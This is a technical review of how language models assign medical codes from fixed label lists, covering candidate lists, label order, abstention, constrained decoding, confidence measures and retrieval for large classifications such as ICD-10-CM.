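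With five candidates, GPT-5.2 returned no invalid codes, and Opus and Sonnet returned one each. But recall was 23–25%, and precision was 16–20%, down from 68–72% when the models quoted phrases and coded them from memory. A model that stays on a list of five can't return the right code if the search didn't find it, and Born and colleagues don't report how often that happened. Their other accuracy measure, character overlap, rose on average from 5–9% to 12–15% with candidates. For each concept, it divides the number of characters that both the model and the reference assign to the concept by the number that either assigns to it. The researchers don't explain why precision fell while overlap rose, so the study is much stronger evidence about invalid codes than about accuracy.

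The accuracy figures also favour the researchers' own product, which reached a recall of 88%. All seven researchers work at Emtelligent, which sells a competing coding system, and they acknowledge that using the company's software to re-annotate the data gave their product an advantage. The reference answers reflect how that software splits phrases and how specific it is, so the language models' recall is probably too low. The counts of invalid codes are unaffected because they depend only on the official release.

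Candidate codes do not work equally well for every model. Hartnett and colleagues found that models without a list gave made-up or partial ICD-10 codes, and sometimes gave a list index instead of a code. Adding retrieved reference material helped some of their models, but others still made up codes.

### Choosing from a short list

The broadest test of whether models stay on a list is *Large language models as medical code selectors* (de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues, 2026), which covers 33 models. It uses ICPC-2, the primary care classification, which has about 1,300 categories by the paper's count. The test queries were 437 expressions that people had typed into a Brazilian coding search engine, such as the Portuguese for "back pain". Each prompt included the top 10 to 200 search results with their codes, and the model had to return one code, or an empty answer if nothing matched.

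Invented codes almost disappeared in most models, and most returned only codes from the search results, though the researchers don't give the number of models. They suspect that including the search results in the prompt caused this, but they did not test it. GPT-4o, the only model they ran without search results, had an F1 of 0.43 without them and 0.76 to 0.81 with them.

Of the 33 models, 28 exceeded an F1 of 0.80 and ten exceeded 0.85. The best, GPT-4.5, reached 0.874. Taking the first search result scored 0.804, so the language models seem to have added little. However, the study's F1 is unusual because it counts a wrong code as a false positive but not as a missed correct code. Suppose 100 expressions each have a correct code on the list, and a model gets 77 right, gets 18 wrong and leaves 5 blank. The study's formula gives 2 × 77 / (2 × 77 + 18 + 5) = 0.87. The usual formula also counts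 the 18 as missed codes, which gives 0.79.

This definition also makes the first-result method look better than it is. The method always gives an answer, so its recall is 1, and its F1 of 0.804 implies a precision of about 0.67. In an earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (2025), GPT-4.5's precision was 0.81 at its best F1. Letting the language model choose therefore raised precision by about 14 percentage points.

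Small models had more basic problems. Llama-3.2-1B followed the required answer format only 1.5% of the time. For a query about stroke, it gave the correct code, K90, but put it in the wrong part of the answer tag. The F1 score of another small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, fell from 0.51 with ten search results to 0.13 with a hundred. Large models were much less affected by the length of the list.

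Another option is to leave the list out of the prompt and apply it afterwards. In *Syndromic Analysis of Sepsis Cohorts Using Large Language Models*, Pak, Kanjilal and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3, a small model with 8 billion parameters, to extract the presenting symptoms of 104,248 hospital patients with possible infections. The model listed up to ten symptoms from each admission note in its own words. Software then matched those words to a vocabulary of 404 signs and symptoms, giving priority to longer matches. Every resulting label is on the list because the software discards whatever it cannot match.

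On 303 notes, the model's labels agreed with those of an infectious disease physician at a kappa of 0.69. Two physicians who both read 100 of the notes agreed at 0.73. The model found 70% of the symptoms the physician had marked, and 68% of its labels matched the physician's. Pak and colleagues also tried asking about five named signs at a time, which is closer to putting the list in the prompt, but this did not improve the results. They had built the vocabulary from an early run of the same model on the same notes, so it probably suited the model's wording better than an official classification would.

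### Names, codes and definitions

A prompt can list labels as names, codes or both. A code alone is useful only if the model knows what it stands for, and models have often been unreliable at that, as Lee and Lindsey's test with fake codes showed. A name is easier to interpret, and software can usually correct a slight misspelling, whereas one wrong digit in a code may produce a different, valid code. The candidate lists in the SNOMED CT and ICPC-2 studies paired each code with a name, which seems the safest choice when the output has to be a code.

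A name can still be too vague to identify a single code. ICPC-2 has four codes that could fit "chest pain": K01 for pain from the heart, L04 for the muscles and bones of the chest, R01 for breathing, and A11 for unspecified pain. The right one depends on the rest of the record. "Drug use" was similarly ambiguous. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning compared a code for drug abuse with one for risk factors and problems with drug use, but the reference listed only one as correct. After reading that reasoning, the researchers decided that the reference was wrong.

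A short definition beside each label, stating what the label includes and excludes, could settle cases like these. Coders and models would also be using the same definitions, so a disagreement would be more likely to reflect the case than the wording. The ICPC-2 study used a single prompt without definitions, so it can't show how much they would help.

### The order of the labels

A model's answer can depend on the order of the list. According to *Soft Contextualized Encoder For User Defined Text Classification* (2026), this happens because a language model encodes each token's position along with its content. The same labels in a different order are therefore a different input.

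The best evidence on the size of the effect comes from film reviews. In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had ten recent models from seven companies rate 200 sentences on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive". They then reversed the numbering, so that 1 meant "very positive", and changed the worked examples to match. This changed between 8.5% and 19.5% of the ratings, depending on the model, with GPT-5.4 the most stable. To account for ordinary randomness, they also repeated identical prompts at a temperature of 0.7. For six of the ten models, reversing the scale changed significantly more answers than repeating the prompt did.

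Moving the worked examples from before the sentence to after it, or splitting them around it, also changed between 13.5% and 61.5% of the ratings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most sensitive, and its accuracy fell by 26 percentage points when the examples came last. Two published methods for correcting bias did not reduce the effect of label order. Of the features the researchers varied one at a time, only reducing the number of labels consistently improved both accuracy and stability.

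The percentages may not carry over to a list of diseases, because diagnoses don't form a scale and reversing numbers changes what each number means as well as where it appears. The ICPC-2 researchers did not test order, but they suggest shuffling the search results. Their lists started with the closest match, and correct codes were most common near the top, so a model that favoured early entries would have looked more accurate than it was. For a fixed list such as LA-VA's, a developer could code the same deaths with the causes in several random orders and count how many answers change.

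### Residual labels and permission to abstain

A prompt may need up to three labels for cases that fit no named disease. A residual label, such as "Other disease", means the patient has a condition that is not on the list. "Undetermined" means the record has too little information to decide. "No finding" means nothing appears to be wrong. Merging these labels loses information, because an unlisted disease, an incomplete record and a healthy patient call for different responses.

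*Evidence-Guided Diagnostic Reasoning for Pediatric Chest Radiology* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used two of the three. Its prompt for reading children's chest X-rays allows four named diseases, "Other disease" and "No finding", with a rule for when to use the last two, but it has no label for an X-ray that the model can't interpret. The researchers also moved any disease with fewer than five cases into the residual category, so its contents depended on the dataset. A model can't work out those contents from the words "Other disease". Naming the main diseases in the category's definition would help, as would a similar definition for LA-VA's residual causes, on which GPT-5 did badly.

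*Coding historical causes of death data with Large Language Models* (Pedersen, Islam and colleagues, 2024) tested an explicit way for models to abstain. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 assigned ICD-10 codes to about 19,000 British deaths from 1861 to 1901. The prompt contained no list of codes, but it told the model to return Æ99.9 instead of guessing when unsure. No ICD-10 code begins with Æ, so software could not confuse this answer with a diagnosis. Using R99, ICD-10's own code for an unspecified cause of death, would have mixed cases where the model was unsure with cases where the death register was vague.

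The models seldom used the reserved code, Æ99.9. GPT-3.5 failed to give the right code for about 6,000 deaths and returned Æ99.9 for 1,101 of them, or 18%. GPT-4 failed on about 3,300 and returned Æ99.9 for 247, or 7%. Llama 2 failed on about 11,600 and never returned Æ99.9. GPT-4 was the most accurate of the three, with 83% correct on at least the first three characters, but when it was wrong it was less likely than GPT-3.5 to return the reserved code. All three models are now old, and newer ones may abstain more often.

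Models can still choose the wrong code from a list. In the ICPC-2 benchmark, 49% of the wrong answers occurred when the search results included a correct code but the model picked another. In another 35%, the expression was too vague for any code, and in the remaining 16%, the search results lacked the right code. The model should have returned an empty answer in the last two groups, so about half of the wrong answers were failures to abstain. For example, Llama-3.2-1B answered the query "inguinal", meaning "of the groin", with the code for groin pain.

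Scoring by F1 can also discourage abstention. With ten search results, GPT-4o had the second-highest precision of the 33 models, at 0.82, but it left many answers blank when a correct code was available, and its F1 was 0.77. Llama 4 Scout almost always answered, and it had a lower precision of 0.73 but a higher F1 of 0.83. A hospital that sends blank answers to a human coder might well prefer GPT-4o.

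The best choice depends on what each outcome costs. Let *p* be the probability that the model's preferred code is right, *w* the cost of a wrong code and *b* the cost of a blank. Answering has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *w*, so it beats leaving a blank only when

*p* > 1 − *b* / *w*

If a human check costs a fifth as much as a wrong code, the model should answer only when *p*, the probability that its code is correct, is above 0.8. Instructions such as "if you are unsure" leave that threshold to the model. They also depend on the model estimating *p* well, which the historical study gives little reason to expect.

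Models can struggle to choose a "none" option even when it is listed. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in medical exam questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. All six models did worse than on the original questions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93% to 84%, o3-mini from 96% to 79%, and Llama 3.3 from 81% to 43%. The sample is small, and the models are from early 2025 or before. Some of the drop is unsurprising, since recognising a right answer is usually easier than ruling out every wrong one, but a coder has to rule out every wrong one whenever a patient's condition is missing from the list.

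### When the true condition is missing

In *Large Language Models for Heterogeneous Data Mining in Liver Disease*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) classified patients at a Beijing hospital into four diseases: chronic hepatitis B, drug-induced liver injury, autoimmune hepatitis and primary biliary cholangitis. They excluded patients with rarer autoimmune diseases, including primary sclerosing cholangitis, because there were too few of them. They also excluded patients with more than one competing liver disease, and they warn that this may make accuracy look better than it would be in practice.

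Suppose a clinic gave a model the same four labels for every patient. A 35-year-old man with ulcerative colitis comes in with itching. Blood tests suggest blocked bile flow, and a scan shows bile ducts that are narrow in some places and wide in others. He lacks the antibodies typical of primary biliary cholangitis. The likely diagnosis is primary sclerosing cholangitis, but it is not on the list. The nearest label is primary biliary cholangitis, which also affects the bile ducts. If the model picks that label, checks for invalid codes won't catch the error. If it writes "primary sclerosing cholangitis", software that enforces the list will reject the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues scored any answer outside their categories as wrong.

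The error also distorts the clinic's totals. In this invented group of 100 patients, the model correctly labels every patient whose disease is on the list, but it labels all five patients with primary sclerosing cholangitis as having primary biliary cholangitis.

| Disease | True number | Four labels | Four labels plus "Other liver disease" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic hepatitis B | 60 | 60 | 60 |
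| Drug-induced liver injury | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Autoimmune hepatitis | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Primary biliary cholangitis | 7 | 12 | 7 |
| Primary sclerosing cholangitis | 5 | 0 | Not listed |
| Other liver disease | 0 | Not listed | 5 |

With four labels, the clinic's count of primary biliary cholangitis is 71% too high, and nothing in the output suggests that a disease is missing from the list. The model would get a perfect score on a test that left out the five patients, as the Beijing study did.

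The last column assumes that the model uses the residual label every time it should. If it used that label for only two of the five patients, the clinic would still count ten cases of primary biliary cholangitis instead of seven. If the prompt asked the model to name the disease in free text before picking a label, the words "primary sclerosing cholangitis" would stay in the record even if the label was wrong. Someone could then count how often they appeared and add the disease to the list.

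## What does enforcing the list during generation add, and what can it cost?

Listing the labels in the prompt makes invalid codes rare, but the model can still generate any text. Constrained decoding blocks, at each step of generation, every token that could not lead to an allowed answer, so the model always returns a label from the list. Researchers still disagree about whether it returns better labels, which is harder to establish.

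### The mask and the trie

Constrained decoding adds an operation between the model's calculation of token probabilities and the selection of a token. The software works out which tokens could continue the text so far towards an allowed answer, sets the probability of all the others to zero (this is the mask), and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. If *A* is the set of allowed tokens at step *t*, the new probability of a token *yₜ* in *A* is

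P_c(*yₜ* | *x*, *y₁*, …, *yₜ₋₁*) = P(*yₜ* | *x*, *y₁*, …, *yₜ₋₁*) / *Zₜ*

where *Zₜ* is the total probability that the model gave to the tokens in *A*. If *Zₜ* is close to 1, the mask has changed almost nothing. If it is close to 0, the model was about to generate something else.

The software needs a quick way to find *A*. For a fixed list of labels it can use a trie, a tree in which strings that start the same way share a branch. Suppose the label set has five causes of death: Diabetes, Pneumonia, Renal Failure, Other Injuries and Other Infectious Diseases. With a simplified tokenizer that treats each word as one token, the trie gives these masks:

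| Text so far | Tokens allowed next |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Diabetes, Pneumonia, Renal, Other |
| Renal | Failure |
| Other | Injuries, Infectious |
| Other Infectious | Diseases |
| Any complete label | Only the marker that ends the answer |

The model's probabilities affect the output only at the start and after "Other", where the tree branches. After "Renal", only one token is possible.

A token may cover only half a word, or several characters of a code. Xu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets*, therefore build the trie from single characters and work out in advance which tokens fit at each point. In ICD-10-CM, the valid codes that begin with "K70." end in 0, 10, 11, 2, 30, 31, 40, 41 or 9. The token "50" fits none of these, so its probability is set to zero and the model cannot output K70.50, which does not exist. The model can still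 output a valid but wrong code, such as K70.31.

The mask takes little time to compute and apply. In Xu and Bouyarmane's tests on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, it took about 0.031 milliseconds per step, while the model's own calculation took roughly 10 milliseconds. A trie of 100,000 strings took 67 milliseconds to build and 8 megabytes to store. Speed becomes a problem mainly on busy servers. With 1,000 labels and 256 simultaneous requests, their system returned 219 answers a second, while XGrammar, a widely used general-purpose tool, returned 7.5.

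### When the model uses a different name

A mask compares spelling, not meaning. Suppose a model reads an interview about a woman with swollen legs who stopped passing urine, and only Diabetes and Renal Failure are allowed. Treating each answer as a single step, the invented probabilities are:

| Answer | Model's probability | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney failure | 0.55 | 0 |
| Diabetes | 0.25 | 0.625 |
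| Renal Failure | 0.15 | 0.375 |
| Other text | 0.05 | 0 |

The allowed answers have a total probability of 0.40, so the probability of Diabetes becomes 0.25 / 0.40 = 0.625, and a model that takes the most probable answer returns Diabetes. But the model had given "Kidney failure" and "Renal Failure", which mean the same thing, a combined probability of 0.70. If the software instead lets the model answer freely and maps synonyms afterwards, it converts the model's answer, "Kidney failure", to Renal Failure.

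Mapping needs a good table of synonyms. Matching by similar spelling would probably link "Kidney failure" to "Renal Failure", because they share a word, but it would not link "heart attack" to "Acute Myocardial Infarction".

The other remedy is to keep the list in the prompt as well as in the mask. When the prompt includes "Renal Failure" among the options, the model will usually use that wording for the same disease. If the list moves 0.50 of the probability from "Kidney failure" to "Renal Failure", the allowed answers have a total probability of 0.90 before masking, and masking raises Renal Failure from 0.65 to 0.65 / 0.90 = 0.72. The riskiest arrangement is to leave the list out of the prompt to save space and rely on the mask alone.

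### Masked and unmasked answers compared

Xu and Bouyarmane tested six open models on four public classification sets, for 24 combinations. In TREC, the models sorted questions by type (42 labels). In MASSIVE, Banking77 and CLINC150, they sorted requests to a voice assistant, a bank and a chatbot by purpose (59 to 150 labels). Every prompt listed the labels, and the wording was the same with and without masking. Software matched each unmasked answer to the closest label.

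Masked answers were always valid, as the mask guarantees. Unmasked answers were valid at least 95% of the time in only 8 of the 24 combinations, even though the prompt included the list. The most accurate method used a mask in 21 of the 24 combinations.

The researchers also tried letting the model reason first, in up to 300 tokens of free text. They then included that text in a second prompt and had the model give the label, with or without a mask. The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of the more informative combinations.

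| Model and label set | Direct, unmasked | Direct, masked | Reasoning first, unmasked | Reasoning first, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, Banking77 | 4.8 | 24.8 | 29.6 | 37.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, TREC | 36.3 | 41.6 | 37.9 | 63.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, CLINC150 | 72.4 | 63.0 | 61.0 | 73.8 |
| Mistral 7B, TREC | 23.0 | 37.6 | 16.4 | 32.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b, CLINC150 | 79.7 | 77.0 | 71.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B, CLINC150 | 87.6 | 83.0 | 86.0 | 80.8 |

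The mask helped most where the model often gave labels that weren't on the list. Without a mask, Qwen3-1.7B gave a valid label for only 6.6% of the Banking77 questions when it answered directly. Reasoning first and masking only the answer was the best method for both Qwen models on all four datasets, and for Qwen3-8B on TREC it scored 21.5 points higher than a direct masked answer. For gpt-oss-20b and Mistral 7B, it was worse than a direct masked answer on all four. Xu and Bouyarmane don't explain this difference between models, but the 300-token limit may have cut some models' output short.

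On CLINC150, masking a direct answer lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 9.4 points and Gemma's by 4.6. These models always took the most probable token, so the mask could not change an answer that already matched a label exactly, because it allowed every token in that answer. The lost points probably came from answers that were close to the right label but didn't match it exactly. The matching software accepted those answers, while the mask led the model to a different label. This would be the same problem as in the kidney example, except that here the prompt included the label list.

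None of the four sets is a coding task. Xu and Bouyarmane also built a trie of the full 2026 ICD-10-CM list and reported 0% accuracy, with or without the mask. They attribute this to the models' limits at that scale, but they describe no clinical text as input, so the result is little evidence about coding. The test does show that software can enforce the whole classification, which general-purpose tools could not do within their time limit.

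### Limits in commercial services

Applying a mask requires control over the model's token probabilities, which anyone running an open model has. Users of a commercial model depend on the provider's version. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, the documentation for its version, states that answers will follow a schema the user supplies, with no invalid value in a field that has a fixed list. The model can still refuse a request on safety grounds, so software must handle deaths that receive no label.

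Providers also limit the length of the list. Xu and Bouyarmane record a maximum of 1,000 values for OpenAI and failures at around 120 for Google's Gemini. For Anthropic they record a 180-second limit on preparing the constraint, which they take to mean a few hundred values. They consulted the providers' pages in February and March 2026, so these figures may be out of date. *500 Enums Limitation in Structured Output*, an undated post on OpenAI's user forum, quotes an error rejecting a list of 520 values because the maximum was 500.

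By those figures, LA-VA's 34 adult causes would fit within every limit, so Chen and McCormick could probably have enforced their list on GPT-5. The roughly 700 codes of ICPC-2 would fit only within OpenAI's limit of 1,000. ICD-10-CM is about 75 times that limit, so a hospital using a commercial model would first have to shorten the list for each patient.

### Does a constraint make the answers worse?

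In 2024, Tam and colleagues reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that models did worse on reasoning tasks when they had to answer in a strict format such as JSON, which lays out data in named fields. Other researchers found similar losses, of 10 to 30% according to one later summary. But the 2024 paper's prompts had faults. One told the model to choose from "four" options but listed seven, and some of the worked examples were unrelated to the task.

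In March 2026, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, offered a mechanism for the loss. They call *Zₜ* the feasible mass. Under step-by-step masking, the probability of a whole answer is the model's original probability divided by the product of the *Zₜ* along the way:

P_c(answer) = P(answer) / (*Z₁* × *Z₂* × … × *Zₙ*)

Masking rescales the probabilities of the allowed tokens at each step, and the product of these rescaling factors differs between answers. Masking therefore changes the relative probabilities of the allowed answers as well as removing the forbidden ones. It favours answers that begin with a likely token but then reach a point where the model would have continued differently without the mask.

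In a trie of causes of death, the residual labels begin with the same word, "Other". Suppose the model gives "Other" a probability of 0.40 as the first token, "Renal" 0.35, "Diabetes" 0.15, "Pneumonia" 0.02 and everything else 0.08. The probability of "Other" is so high because the model's likely continuation is "Other kidney disease", which is not on the list. After "Other", the model gives "Infectious" a probability of 0.06 and "Injuries" 0.01. After "Renal", it gives "Failure" a probability of 1.

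| Label | Model's own probability | Rescaled over whole labels | Masked step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renal Failure | 0.350 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Diabetes | 0.150 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Other Infectious Diseases | 0.024 | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| Pneumonia | 0.020 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Other Injuries | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

For Other Infectious Diseases, the tokens the list allows hold 0.92 of the probability at the first step and 0.07 at the second, so enforcing the list raises the label's probability from 0.024 to 0.024 / (0.92 × 0.07) = 0.37. Always taking the most probable token does worse, because the model chooses "Other" first and then has to choose an infection, a cause to which it had given a probability of 2.4%. Labels that put the distinctive word first, such as "Infectious disease, other", would avoid this problem, and so would scoring every label whole before choosing.

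Reddy and colleagues measure the distortion by summing log(1 / *Zₜ*) over the steps, and they call the total the projection tax. It is about 0.08 for Renal Failure here and 2.7 for Other Infectious Diseases. The projection tax is also high in JSON, because a model that would otherwise start with a sentence has to start with a brace.

They also tried to separate the effect of the mask from that of the prompt. Six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters answered 500 mathematics problems with a plain prompt, then with a prompt that described the required JSON format, and then with that second prompt plus a mask. Describing the format lowered scores by 0.2 to 5.2 percentage points, and adding the mask lowered them by a further 9 to 28. The largest model scored 76.0% with the plain prompt, 70.8% with the format prompt and 47.6% with the mask added.

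Their remedy is to let the model write an unconstrained draft, then generate the masked answer with the draft in its context. The draft makes the required format and the right content more probable, so the mask has less to remove. In one of their examples, the model must solve 3(2*x* − 1) = 81 for *x*. With the mask alone, it answered 27, the value of 2*x* − 1, but with a draft it correctly answered 14. Drafting raised average accuracy across six models and four sets of problems from 32.9% to 43.5%.

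### Reasoning first, in a single call

Two months earlier, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Constraining*, had proposed much the same separation without a second call to the model. The model reasons freely until it generates the marker that would normally end its text. The software intercepts the marker, switches on the mask and has the model add a short answer in the required format. This takes 5 to 20 extra tokens. When the researchers also let an opening brace switch on the mask, it sometimes cut the reasoning off midway, and one model's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 93.4% to 61.9%.

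Their tests include DDXPlus, in which the model has to pick one of 49 diagnoses. It is the closest of these benchmarks to diagnosis coding, although the model diagnoses a patient rather than coding a record. The two models they ran on it are from 2024.

| Method on DDXPlus | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Mask on the whole output, reasoning included | 23.4% | 53.0% |
| Free reasoning, then a second model extracts the diagnosis | 12.0% | 22.9% |
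| Free reasoning, then a mask on the answer only | 30.6% | 50.1% |

Constraining only the answer raised Llama's score by 7 points and lowered Gemma's by 3, so the test does not show whether masked reasoning harms diagnosis. Using a second model to extract the diagnosis scored lowest for both, partly because that model sometimes added words around a correct diagnosis, which was then marked wrong.

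The masked answer can also contradict the reasoning before it. In one case the model's reasoning ended with $52,500 but the answer field contained 52, perhaps because the format did not allow a comma. In another, the reasoning ended with 0 and the field contained 30. A coding system could make the same mistake, for example by concluding renal failure in its reasoning and then giving the label Diabetes. A simple program could compare the label with the conclusion of the reasoning and send mismatches to a person.

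### The October proof and its assumption

Four of the same researchers returned to the dispute in October 2026. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that a mask on the answer cannot lower expected accuracy if the prompt, the required format and the reasoning stay the same. The proof takes one step from the formula above. Let *Y\** be the right answer. If *Y\** is allowed, its probability under the mask is

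P_c(*Y\**) = P(*Y\**) / (*Z₁* × … × *Zₙ*)

Each *Zₜ* is at most 1, so their product is too, and dividing by it either raises the probability of *Y\** or leaves it unchanged. The probability rises whenever the mask removes a token with nonzero probability on the way to *Y\**.

They then ran eleven open models on mathematics problems and on a puzzle that asks for the last letters of several names. Masked answers were usually more accurate when the prompts and formats matched. The most consistent gains, of up to 17.4%, came from masks that restricted the answer's content as well as its layout, for example to exactly four letters. A list of causes of death also restricts content. They conclude that the losses reported in earlier work came mostly from comparing runs that used different prompts and output formats.

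The proof depends on the right answer being in the allowed set. If it isn't, the constrained model has zero probability of giving it, however high the unconstrained model's probability would have been. This happens with the man who has primary sclerosing cholangitis when the list contains only four other liver diseases. It also happens with a patient discharged in November 2026 with dilated cardiomyopathy if the software still uses the 2026 list, which lacks the new codes for that disease. With a prompt and no mask, the model could still write the missing disease or code, and someone might notice. A residual label, a label for undetermined causes and an up-to-date list therefore matter more with a mask than with a prompt alone.

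In the proof, an answer also counts as wrong if it doesn't match the required form, even if it is a synonym of the correct label. In the kidney example, masking raises the probability of the exact words "Renal Failure" from 0.15 to 0.375, as the proof guarantees. A system that mapped synonyms to the listed labels would have had a 0.70 chance of reaching the same label.

Scoring may explain much of the conflict with Reddy and colleagues, who counted a correct answer in the wrong format as correct. Unequal prompts cannot explain the loss in their mathematics test, which used the same format prompt with and without a mask. Their mask also applied from the first token, so it changed the reasoning, which the proof holds fixed. The two results are compatible if masks do harm during the reasoning and little or none afterwards. That is the most useful reading for coding, where the label is short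 and the model can reason first. The evidence is still indirect, since these experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, mostly on puzzles and mathematics, and nobody has run the comparison on patient records.

### Label probabilities as a measure of confidence

With a closed label set, the software can calculate a probability for every label as well as pick one. A coding department could use these probabilities to decide which records a person should check. The earlier rule for leaving a blank, which compared the cost of a wrong code with the cost of a check, also needs them.

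*LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, November 2026) compares ways of measuring a model's confidence in its answer. The tests covered eleven open models, which answered without reasoning first, on five non-medical text datasets with 3 to 151 labels. Some methods used the token probabilities in a trie. Others used the confidence the model stated when asked, or how often the most common answer came up in ten attempts.

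They judged each method on discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the confidence figure separates right answers from wrong ones. They measured it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. For example, answers with a confidence of 80% should be right 80% of the time. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

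| Source of the confidence figure | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, whole label | 0.764 | 0.223 |
| Token probabilities, averaged over branch points | 0.754 | 0.185 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.741 | 0.227 |
| Stated percentage, after the answer | 0.658 | 0.212 |
| Stated on a five-point verbal scale, after the answer | 0.636 | 0.150 |
| Ten sampled answers | 0.569 | 0.254 |

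The figures are averages over nine of the models. Token probabilities were best at ranking answers, so they suit a department that can check only the least certain tenth of its codes. The verbal scale was better calibrated, but an average gap of 15 points between confidence and accuracy is still too wide for a rule such as "accept anything above 80%". Any of these confidence scores would need adjusting against a sample of local records with known codes. LA-VA's calibration step made a similar adjustment to the high, medium and low confidence that GPT-5 reported for the causes of death it assigned.

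Longer labels tend to get lower probabilities because more token probabilities are multiplied together. "Other Non-communicable Diseases", for example, has more tokens than "Stroke". Averaging per token can overcorrect, because once a long label has only one possible ending, its last tokens are nearly certain and pull the average up. Cook and Song count only the tokens where the trie branches. This also cut the number of calculations by 88 to 96% on the three largest label sets.

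Replacing each label with a single letter avoids the length problem, but it lowered accuracy by about 3 to 6 points, which is one more reason to have the model choose among names rather than arbitrary codes. The mask made almost no difference to accuracy in this study. Models that gave plain labels were right 72.4% of the time without it and 72.3% with it.

A probability calculated after masking can be badly misleading when the model favored an answer outside the list. In the kidney example, masking would raise the probability of Diabetes from 25% to 62.5%. Recording the feasible mass (the total probability on the list before masking, here 0.40) next to the label would expose the problem. Reddy and colleagues already use feasible mass to choose between several drafts.

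Reasoning first creates a different problem, because the label's probability then has little to do with how uncertain the case is. Once the model has written in its draft that the woman died of renal failure, it will give that label a probability close to 1, because it only has to copy the conclusion. In the algebra example, the probability of the right answer after the draft was about 1.0. That probability measures how clearly the draft states a conclusion. Running the reasoning several times and counting the conclusions would capture more of the uncertainty, but would take several times the computation. Sampling did badly in Cook and Song's study, but their models sampled only labels, so nobody yet knows how well it would work with reasoning.

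## What can be done when there are too many codes to list?

The ICD-10-CM descriptions total roughly 2.5 million tokens, which is too long to paste into a prompt. The input limits of six recent models range from 128,000 to 1 million tokens (Yock, Cao and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*), so even the largest could hold less than half the list. The instructions take up more room still. In the 2019 release, the alphabetical index is 1,304 pages and the tabular list is 1,942, according to *Tasks over Application Manuals*.

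A larger limit would not solve the problem, because the software would have to send the whole list with every record, and some small models in the ICPC-2 study performed much worse with a hundred options than with ten. Constrained decoding can keep the list out of the prompt and still block every invalid code, but the model must then pick the right code for a diagnosis without seeing the list.

Models often don't know which code matches a given description. In *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026), a model could ask unlimited questions of a program that had the official descriptions of the right codes but removed the codes themselves from its replies. On one set of synthetic notes, the model still reached an F1 of only 44%, because it had to recall the code for each description from memory and often wrote a closely related one instead. Developers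 have therefore looked for ways to show the model a small number of codes together with their names.

### Walking down the tree

*Automated clinical coding using off-the-shelf large language models* (Boyle, Kascenas and colleagues, 2023) uses the tree structure of the codes. The model is given the clinical note and the descriptions of the ICD chapters, and is asked to pick the relevant ones. Further prompts list the blocks in each chosen chapter, then the categories in each chosen block, and so on until the model reaches codes with no subdivisions. For the invented patient with cirrhosis, the path runs from diseases of the digestive system to diseases of the liver, alcoholic liver disease (K70), alcoholic cirrhosis (K70.3) and finally K70.30.

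The model never has to recall a code from memory, and a new code only has to be added to the tree. But if the model skips a branch, it misses every code below it. In the invented note, the code for alcohol dependence is in the chapter on mental disorders, and the code for long-term insulin use is in a chapter on factors that influence health. A model that opened only the digestive, endocrine and circulatory chapters would miss two of the five codes at the first step. Even a model that made the right choice 90% of the time at each of five levels would reach only 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of the codes.

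On 250 clinical case reports, GPT-4 found 83.5% of the right chapters, 50.1% of the right blocks and 40.1% of the right categories. In the end it returned 33.1% of the right codes, compared with 24.2% when a simple prompt asked for codes from memory. Its precision was only 8.7%, partly because it accepted several similar codes at once, such as those for glandular fever with and without complications for one patient.

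The descent did better on rare codes. Its macro F1 was 0.225, slightly above the 0.216 of PLM-ICD, a classifier trained on American hospital records. Its micro F1 was lower, at 0.138 compared with 0.219 for PLM-ICD. Later systems still have to deal with early mistakes that subsequent steps cannot correct.

### Extracting diagnoses and searching for codes

Most newer systems start from the diagnoses in the record instead of the top of the tree. MedCodER, which Baksi, Soba and colleagues (2025) describe in *MedCodER*, works in three steps. One of its test notes mentions treatment options for "left shoulder impingement":

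1. **Extract.** The language model lists each diagnosis with the sentences that support it and a first guess at the code. Here it guessed M75.40, impingement of an unspecified shoulder. Software checks that the extracted text really occurs in the record.
2. **Retrieve.** Software uses an embedding model to find the code descriptions closest in meaning to the diagnosis. The best match was M75.42, impingement of the left shoulder. The descriptions include synonyms from a large medical vocabulary, so the record need not use the official wording.
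3. **Select.** The language model ranks its own guess and the retrieved codes together, looking only at the diagnosis and its supporting sentences. It chose M75.42, which was correct.

The retrieved codes form the candidate list, so the model chooses from a handful of options for each diagnosis instead of some 75,000. Baksi and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4o on 184 notes from simulated doctor's visits. They had assigned 360 codes to these notes with help from an experienced coder.

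| Method | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedCodER, top code for each diagnosis | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| PLM-ICD | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Simple prompt, no list | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Descent of the tree, at most 50 model calls | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

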